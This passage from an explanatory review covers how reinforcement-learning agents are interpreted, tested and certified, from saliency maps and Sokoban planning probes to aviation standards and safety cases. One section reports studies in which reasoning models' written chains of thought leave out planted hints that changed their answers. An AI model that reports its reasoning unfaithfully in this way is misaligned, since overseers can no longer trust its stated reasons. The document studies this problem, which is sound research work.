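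One ReShap question gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. These values are all below the SILVER tree's thresholds for those features (14,173.3, 2,304.7 and 6,694.6 respectively), so the answer is action 7. Someone can get this right without knowing the game or what the features mean. Even perfect accuracy would show only that people can follow the tree, not that they understand the agent.

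It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants used. The ReShap questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree they supposedly refer to begins with feature 13. The questions do fit the tree in the SILVER paper.

A more useful study would give people the tree of an agent with a known fault, such as running past coins, and count how many notice. It could also include trees without faults, to test whether people trust the right ones. High average trust isn't a good result in itself, because participants might be trusting a tree that misrepresents the agent.

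### Learning readable rules directly

A modeller can avoid the question of fidelity by training a readable policy from the start, so that the rules people read are the ones that run. Before settling on Q-tables for MABLe, Junges and Klügl tested genetic programming, which creates many candidate programs, keeps the best performers, and alters and recombines them. Its results were readable too, but they preferred reinforcement learning because its table also records which actions turned out badly.

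Trees are harder to train than networks. Small changes to a network's weights alter its behaviour gradually, but a small change to a threshold in a tree usually has no effect, and occasionally switches the action in some situation abruptly. Some researchers therefore train "soft" trees, which blend the results of both branches, then convert each blend into a yes-or-no condition. The conversion can alter the behaviour, so they have to test the tree again.

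A modeller can also describe the environment to a language model and have it write the agent's rules as a program. The modeller then runs the program and asks for a better version based on the results. The conditions can have meaningful names, such as "predator in view", but a name or comment may not match what the code does. A function called "hide from predator" might only move the agent to the nearest wall, so the modeller still has to read and test the code.

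Training a readable policy directly doesn't ensure that it learns the intended goal. In the corridor, "go right" would still earn the highest possible training return. But a reader can see at once that the rule doesn't include the coin, and so can be sure that the agent ignores it.

### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that people should use readable models from the start when decisions have serious consequences. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the inputs are structured and meaningful. The argument mainly concerns predictions, such as whether someone will commit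 another crime, where a mistake in one case doesn't change the next as it does in a closed loop.

The power-grid tree seems to support Rudin, since it outperformed the network and its inputs had clear meanings. But Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that their network may not have been fully trained, so it was a fairly weak competitor. Ringer and Tokic compared networks with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, before any pruning, on a wider range of tasks:

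| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well on three of the tasks and better on Lunar Lander, but lost roughly half the return on the last two tasks. These involve running or walking with six joints that each need a continuously varying force. A tree with 1,024 leaves can produce at most 1,024 combinations of forces, and Ringer and Tokic think this limit probably explains the loss. A tree of that size is too big to read, so a readable one would probably do even worse.

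This is strong evidence that imitating a network with a tree can greatly reduce performance, but weaker evidence against readable policies in general. A few formulas might control the joints better than a thousand fixed combinations of forces. In ReShap, the best format also depended on the task. For the spacecraft agent trained with PPO, logistic regression kept 99.1% of the network's return and the tree kept 81.8%, but trees did better for the Ms. Pac-Man agents.

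In an agent-based model, a lower return may not be a drawback. An engineer wants the grid to stay up as long as possible, but an ecologist wants prey that behave like fish, and real fish don't maximise a score that weighs captures against blue spheres. If a tree with ten leaves forages slightly less efficiently than the network but flees at a realistic distance, it is the better model, and the ecologist can also read its rules.

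## Explaining decisions from inputs, internal features and stated reasons

A surrogate policy describes what an agent does across many states, but a modeller may want to explain a single action, such as why a prey agent just turned left. Researchers look for explanations in the agent's inputs, in the numbers inside its network and, if the agent is a language model, in the reasons it writes out. Each explanation is a hypothesis about what caused the action, and the modeller can test it by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes.

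### Maps of important inputs

Many game-playing agents receive the game as an image. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. In the simplest method, a program alters one part of the image, runs the network again and measures the difference:

saliency of part i = |f(x) − f(x with part i altered)|

One group of methods alters part of the image x and measures the change in an output of the network, f(x), such as its score for moving left. The program repeats this for every part. Some of these methods blur a small patch, and others paint over a whole object in the background colour. Another group uses the network's weights to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

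People often infer from the map what the agent has learned. In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. If the map highlights the tunnel, people may naturally conclude that the agent aims at tunnels.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be very hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

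They then tested three hypotheses of their own by altering the game instead of the image. In Breakout, they moved the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but the highlighting faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right.

The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by an amount that depended on the change, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but its brightness didn't show how much the agent's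 play depended on the score. In the last test, the map seemed to highlight enemies near the player, but measurements over 1,000 frames showed almost no relationship between highlighting and distance. Moving the enemies closer also barely changed the highlighting.

These are only three hypotheses about one kind of agent, so they don't show how often such claims are wrong. The Breakout test also checks the saliency map more directly than it checks the agent. To find out whether the agent aims at tunnels, someone would have to move the tunnel and count how often the ball goes in. Still, the tests support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. The researchers also point out that blurring part of an image creates a picture the game could never produce, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to ordinary play.

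### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball past each other. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights. An agent can therefore play well by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle, just as the agent in the corridor could earn the same return by going to the coin or going right.

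Delfosse and colleagues found out which one their agents followed because they had built the agents to be readable. A program listed the objects on the screen and calculated relations between them, such as vertical distance. A small network learned to choose actions using this information, and VIPER then converted the network into a decision tree. In one game state, the tree's action depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. The researchers examined the opponent's movements more closely and realised why this worked.

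They then tested whether ordinary agents, which learn from images, had the same weakness. When they made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Yet saliency maps for the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. A saliency map shows which inputs affect the output but not how the agent uses them. An agent that used the ball to decide when to move and the opponent's paddle to decide where to move would produce a similar map.

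Hiding the opponent also gives the agent an unfamiliar picture, which might disrupt its play even if it normally follows the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used a milder change. Their opponent remained visible but stopped moving while the ball travelled towards the agent, which shouldn't make the game any harder. The table shows the average margin of victory, which can range from −21 to 21:

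| Learning algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA had the second-lowest score in ordinary Pong but performed far better than the others after the change, so a modeller who chose an agent by its ordinary score would have rejected the most robust one.

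The problem seen in Pong also occurs in other games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When Blüml and colleagues made this trivial by stopping all the cars, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0. They also asked people to play 15 games and then an altered version of each, and people scored higher on the altered version in 13 of them. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because everyone played the altered version last and had only 10 to 15 minutes of training beforehand, but it can't explain why the agents got so much worse.

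Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. The new agents scored about as well in ordinary Pong (17.5, compared with 17.2) and could also play against the invisible opponent. This was easy because the agents received a list of named objects, which an agent that learns from images doesn't have.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the shortcut as previously unknown. However, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported experiments with a custom version of Pong suggesting that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball might use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position.

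### Decoding a plan inside a network

Instead of studying the inputs, researchers can study a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A common tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict some fact from the activations. For each possible answer k, it calculates a weighted sum:

score for k = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

The g values are activations, and the w values are weights that the researcher fits using examples with known answers. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the activations and see if the agent behaves differently.

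Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network had a memory and processed each observation three times before acting, but nobody had programmed it to plan ahead.

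If the agent did plan, it should be possible to predict what it was going to do from its activations. For each square, Bush and colleagues used probes to try to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it needed just 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

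They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the picture of the board instead of the activations. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might solve the puzzle itself, and its success would then reveal nothing about the agent. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, as they should if it used the time to improve its plan.

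To find out whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on that route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, and repeated the tests with random weights of a similar size:

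| Layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, although their success varied widely between sets. Without this comparison, the 56.2% in the first layer would look like stronger evidence than it is. The third-layer results are much more convincing and show that the agent's internal plan affects what it does many steps later.

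### How much work one small network took

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban network of the same design in more detail. Its memory has 96 *channels*, each with one activation for every square of the board. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and identified 59 that held parts of the plan and 16 with other functions, such as marking the targets or the next move. They couldn't find a clear meaning for the remaining 21.

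They checked these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing more channels could explain part of this difference, so they also erased just 37 randomly chosen plan channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3%.

Changing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than using probes. Changing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict the plan well without identifying the activations that control the agent.

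The network builds its plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a route hits a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase the dead end. The reward function subtracts 0.1 points per step, which favours short routes. The network keeps whichever route connects first, without comparing lengths, and this is usually the shorter one because it takes less time to build.

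Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route. Ordinary levels would rarely reveal this because the shorter route usually connects first. The same kind of ambiguity causes goal misgeneralisation, though it does little harm here. Someone who only watched the agent play would have had no reason to try this experiment.

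Understanding the mechanism also helped to fix a failure on larger levels. The network had trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activations faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25.

Taufeeque and colleagues still couldn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes its plan. They found similar structures in four more networks, but all had the same design and played the same game. That design is unusually easy to study because every activation in a channel corresponds to a square on the board.

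The prey's network has no such layout, but a modeller could still use a probe. The simulation records exactly when a predator is in view, so examples with known answers would be easy to collect. If a probe could detect the predator from the hidden units, the modeller could add the probe's weights to the activations when no predator was in view. If the prey then ran behind a barrier, that would be good evidence that this information triggers the behaviour. If nothing happened, the network might still use the information in a form that a linear probe can't capture.

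### Reasons that language models write out

Many language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. The same network generates both this text and the answer. The text may leave out something that influenced the answer, so it is not equivalent to a record of which rules fired in a rule-based program, although it can look like one.

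Researchers often plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical design. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added sentence saying a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, another language model judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Searching for the word "professor" wouldn't be enough, because a model might mention the professor when checking its answer without having relied on the hint.

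*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with 12 reasoning models, 498 questions and six types of misleading hint. For example, some hints appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, and others involved information about how its answer would be graded. The paper analyses 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, comparing the model's thinking, usually thousands of tokens long, with the answer the user sees.

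The thinking and the answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases. The rate was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The main worry, as the title suggests, is that a model shows awareness of the hint in its thinking but omits it from the answer. A modeller should therefore save the thinking as well as the answer. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring, though, because a model that never mentioned the hint in either place wouldn't diverge.

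In some of these cases, the hint may not have caused the answer. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without a hint and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It would then choose the hinted wrong option 10% of the time anyway, and would have no reason to mention the hint when it did. Counting only answers that switch, as in the professor test, removes many of these cases. But a model's answers can also vary by chance, so it is better to ask each question several times with and without the hint.

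*Thought Branches* (2025) extends this idea by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers it reaches. This can show whether a hint affects the answer early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. It can also reveal a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of which mentions the hint.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits a hint that changed its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to evaluate an option it would otherwise have rejected, and the written reasons might then be what led it to choose that option. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, but a modeller who wants to know why the answer changed still won't learn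 from the text that the hint caused it.

Other tests don't need a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses a form of metamorphic testing to check whether models give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments must be wrong, even if both seem sensible. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

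A tester can also edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a serious mistake, the answer probably didn't depend much on that part of the reasoning.

These tests would suit simulations in which language models play people. Suppose a simulated household writes that it is saving more because interest rates have risen. The modeller can run the same decision many times at both the old rate and the new one. If the household saves the same amount either way, the stated reason is wrong.

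### Whether explanations help people

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 250 papers and sorts their methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. User studies of explanations for single actions have had mixed results. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another bar charts of the rewards the agent expected, a third both, and a fourth neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group without explanations. With about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit from either explanation alone.

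The bar charts use a method called *reward decomposition*, in which the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part of its reward function and chooses the action with the highest total. For prey, the parts would be blue spheres, red spheres and captures:

| Action | Blue spheres | Red spheres | Captures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 6.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 4.8 |
| Turn away | 5.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 4.7 |

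With these invented numbers, the prey agent moves towards the predator because it expects the extra food to outweigh the greater risk of capture. A saliency map might highlight the predator here, wrongly suggesting that the agent was trying to avoid it. However, a modeller couldn't simply add the charts to the existing prey agent, because it has to learn the separate values during training. The values are also only the agent's estimates, as with HIGHLIGHTS.

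*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that reward decomposition charts substantially improved people's ability to judge an agent's preferences. An earlier study had found little benefit from adding saliency maps to video summaries. One likely reason is that the charts show preferences directly, whereas people have to infer them from a saliency map.

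This also makes the test fairly easy. If a chart shows that an agent expects to gain far more from food than it loses from captures, a participant can read the answer from it without learning anything else about the agent. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes two studies of explanations that show what would have happened after a different action. Its participants also had to say which of two parts of the reward an agent preferred. Predicting actions in new situations would be a harder test.

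How good a prediction score is depends partly on how many actions people could choose from. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares data from Anderson and colleagues, where people chose between four possible actions, with a new study that had 144. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in the first and 0.7% in the second. With so many actions, it also makes sense to give some credit for a near miss, since someone who predicts a square next to the one the agent chose understands the agent better than someone who predicts a square on the far side of the board.

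Someone who can predict an agent correctly in ordinary situations may still miss a fault. In Pong, a person who believed that the agent followed the ball would predict nearly all its moves correctly, because the opponent's paddle is almost always at the same height as the ball. The saliency maps would have supported that belief. To find out whether an explanation helps people detect such faults, researchers would have to ask them what the agent will do when the opponent stops moving.

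## Which steps have an agreed procedure in standards and reporting rules

An assessor who has to approve an agent needs a procedure that specifies which of these checks to require and what counts as passing. Aviation has long had such a procedure for conventional software, and standards bodies are trying to extend it to machine learning. Agent-based modellers have no regulator, but they have a common format for describing their models.

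### How aviation checks conventional software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. Developers start with requirements, break them down into more detailed ones and write code to meet those. They also keep records linking each requirement to its code and each piece of code to a requirement, so that they can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

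Developers base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The standard requires more thorough coverage where a failure would be more dangerous. At level C, where a failure could significantly add to the crew's workload, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every branch. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

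For example, the predator sees the prey if the prey is close enough, inside the 80-degree cone and not behind a barrier. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A. In one test, all three conditions hold and the predator chases. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and the predator roams. If a programmer had added code that makes the predator freeze in corners, tests based on the predator's two rules would probably never run that code, and the coverage measurement would show that it had not been run.

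### Why this doesn't work for a trained network

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the aviation standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE, gives two reasons why machine learning doesn't fit this procedure. People can't directly understand a learned model's design, and they can't directly trace its details to the functions the aircraft needs.

In the prey's network, no separate code implements a requirement such as "move away from a visible predator". A modeller can trace the requirement to the −1 for captures, but that number is part of the training program, and the finished agent does not use it. Tracing from the weights back to requirements also fails, because each weight can affect many behaviours.

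Code coverage becomes too easy to achieve with a neural network. The program that runs the network does the same multiplications and additions for every observation, so one test can run every line. If the prey's hidden units were ReLUs, two tests could in principle switch every unit both on and off, yet leave almost every combination of on and off units untested. Coverage also wouldn't reveal the CoinRun agent's habit of running past coins, because no separate piece of code produces it.

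*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. With reinforcement learning, an assessor can't even inspect a fixed dataset before training, because the agent's actions determine what data it learns from.

### What the aviation bodies have decided

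SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it excludes reinforcement learning. It also requires the model to stop learning before use and excludes anything more critical than level C. In August 2025 the two organizations said that a second issue would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

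At that point they planned to publish the first issue in June 2026 and were still working through about 1,800 comments. *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the group responsible, lists that issue as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group is also preparing a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due by 30 June 2027, so the second issue will probably take considerably longer.

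The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved faster, but only in draft guidance. In June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which it describes as extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, among other techniques (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August. The latest final version, from March 2024, does not include this extension.

EASA's concept paper isn't binding. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, EASA uses a precise description of the system's operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can then check that the system produced an output within the declared conditions, even if nobody can trace that output to a rule. A modeller following this approach would have to write down which situations an agent must handle, but not what it should do in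 them.

EASA is also preparing formal rules. Its first proposal dates from 10 November 2025, almost seven months before the draft guidance on reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency still had to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

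The *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, has guidelines for verification and validation, but it concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

### A safety case in six stages

The most complete procedure for reinforcement learning comes from academic research. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out six stages for building one for a machine-learning component. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the method and called the result AMLAS-RL:

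| Stage | What the team does | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the system and its environment, and decides which safety requirements apply to the learned component | List of those requirements |
| 2. Requirements | Turns them into requirements that engineers can train and test for | Safety requirements for the agent |
| 3. Data management | Decides what experience the agent needs | Data requirements with a justification, and plans for training, internal testing and verification |
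| 4. Learning | Writes the reward function, trains candidates and chooses one | Development log, trained model and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Has a separate team test the model, using a plan the developers haven't seen | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the whole system | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

At each stage, the team also writes an argument for why the evidence is good enough. If the agent fails, the team goes back to an earlier stage.

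Stage 3 needed the most adaptation. In supervised learning, the team checks whether the dataset is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. AMLAS-RL applies the same criteria to the training process. The simulator should reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and give the agent the inputs it will receive in use. The training plan should make the agent explore enough. CoinRun's training levels would have failed the completeness check if the team had listed coin positions as part of the environment.

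Imrie and colleagues also advise treating the reward as evidence of little more than whether the agent is learning. This is sounder than counting rising reward as evidence of validity, as Olmez's thesis did.

### A vehicle that failed verification

Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its 250 units of energy run out. It must do so in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers tested it first, and the verification team then ran its own checks:

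| Measure | Developers' random runs | Verifiers' random runs | Runs starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two of its three targets when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend returning to stage 3, and only describe what stage 6 would involve. The separate team was useful because the vehicle had passed the developers' own tests.

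However, the verdict depends on choices that the procedure leaves open. The verifiers did 500 random runs, so the 60.8% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 65%. For the 250 runs near the obstacle, the interval is about 51% to 64%. Neither result establishes whether the true rate is above 60%. Two careful teams could also disagree about whether the 60% target should apply to deliberately difficult starts.

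The test for unsafe zones doesn't match the requirement either, because the requirement limits the time spent there in each mission, but the team measured the average across missions. If nine missions out of ten spent no time in an unsafe zone and the tenth spent 155 steps there, the average would be 15.5 steps, well within the limit.

The model checking adds less than it seems to. The verifiers estimated the probabilities in their simplified model from 5,000 ordinary runs, so the results are unlikely to differ much from those of the random tests. The model also leaves out the vehicle's distance from the goal, which should strongly affect its chance of arriving.

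Some of the published formulas are also wrong. State 2 means a collision and state 3 means arrival, but the formulas to be checked swap them. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and arrive in no more than 10%. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for each crash. The results suggest the programs were correct, but someone who retrained the vehicle from the paper could end up with one that drives toward obstacles.

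AMLAS also assumes that the requirements from stage 1 are correct, and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. The vehicle met its target even though about a third of the developers' runs ended because it ran out of energy. Deciding whether a delivery vehicle should be allowed to fail this often is part of validation, but most of the six stages concern verification.

Imrie and colleagues mention one earlier application, a 2024 safety case for a learned component on a small physical car. It used only three of the original AMLAS stages and applied them after the component existed. There is also at least one rival procedure, presented in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), whose group includes US Army researchers.

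### Describing a learned policy in a simulation

Agent-based modellers usually describe their models with the ODD protocol, which stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced it in 2006 and have revised it twice. Authors first state the model's purpose, then describe its agents, its processes and the order in which the processes run. They also explain what the agents can sense, what their objectives are, how they adapt to changes and whether they learn. Finally, authors describe each process in enough detail for someone else to program it.

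ODD+D, a 2013 extension of ODD, adds questions about human decisions, such as which theory or data the decision rules come from and whether social norms play a part.

ODD works well for the predator. Its description of the order of events is an obvious place to state that chasing takes priority over roaming. For the prey, the modeller could list the sensors and give the reward function as the objective. But ODD's question about learning concerns changes during the simulation, when the prey's weights are already fixed. A modeller could therefore truthfully answer that the prey don't learn, and leave out the training.

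A useful description of a learned policy would add:

- the reward function, with the size of each term and the discount factor
- the training environment, including how it varies and how other agents behave in it
- the learning algorithm, its settings and the number of training steps
- the random seeds, the number of networks trained and the reason for choosing one
- the trained weights, and whether the agent picks actions at random or always takes the most probable one

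The weights matter most to someone who wants to test the same agent, because repeating the same training on another computer may produce a different agent. They are also easy to share, since the prey's two hidden layers would take up about 92 kilobytes with 50 inputs and four bytes per parameter.

The VISA protocol already covers much of the training record. Some developers also publish their own records. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* lists the agent's training environment, inputs, actions and reward function. The reward combines staying on route, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding excessive commands. To predict how the agent will trade these off, a reader would also need to know the weight of each in the reward.

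A validation also remains useful only as long as the model's stated purpose stays the same. *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* follows earlier work in stating that modellers have to repeat the modelling process if they use an existing model for a new purpose. If an ecologist wanted to use the illustrative prey model to predict how real fish respond to artificial reefs, sharing the weights would reduce the training needed, but not the validation.

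### Where testers still disagree

Testing is the most active part of this field, but it has no agreed procedure either. *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, 2026) reviews 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, more than half of them from 2023 and 2024. It identifies eleven main gaps, including a lack of validation in real-world applications and a need for specialised tests of generalisation and fairness.

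They also describe four wider challenges. Tests find faults inconsistently because of randomness, and checking whether testing has been thorough enough takes too much computation. Faults are hard to identify because failure means something different for these agents than for ordinary software. Researchers tend to evaluate their methods on simple tasks with underdeveloped test oracles.

Sunba and colleagues found that research concentrates on single agents, robustness and safety. Agent-based modellers often train many agents together and care more about realism than safety, so this research doesn't meet their needs well.

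The table below lists the main steps in validating a learned policy. "Agreed" means that a standards body has adopted a method or that most of the field uses it, and "competing" means that several methods exist and the field has not settled on one.

| Step | Method | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the agents, environment and order of events | Agreed | ODD |
| Record the training | Competing | VISA, the AMLAS-RL development log and developers' own formats |
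| Write down the intended behaviour | None | AMLAS-RL covers safety requirements, but not aims such as hiding |
| Check the code that trains and runs the network | Agreed | Tracing and code coverage, as for other software |
| Trace the learned behaviour to requirements | None | EASA's draft guidance uses declared operating conditions as a substitute |
| Choose test situations | Competing | Random testing, fuzzing and testing the hardest settings first |
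| Decide whether a run failed | None | Testers set their own criteria for each task |
| Decide when to stop testing | None | Code coverage no longer helps |
| Prove stated properties | Competing | Several tools for single decisions, but less mature ones for whole runs |
| Make the policy understandable | Competing | Decision trees, short programs and probes |
| Compare the behaviour with the real system | Competing | Stylised facts, multiple patterns and experiments on people |
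| Combine the evidence into a verdict | Competing | AMLAS-RL and RLQP, with ED-324/ARP6983 deferring reinforcement learning |
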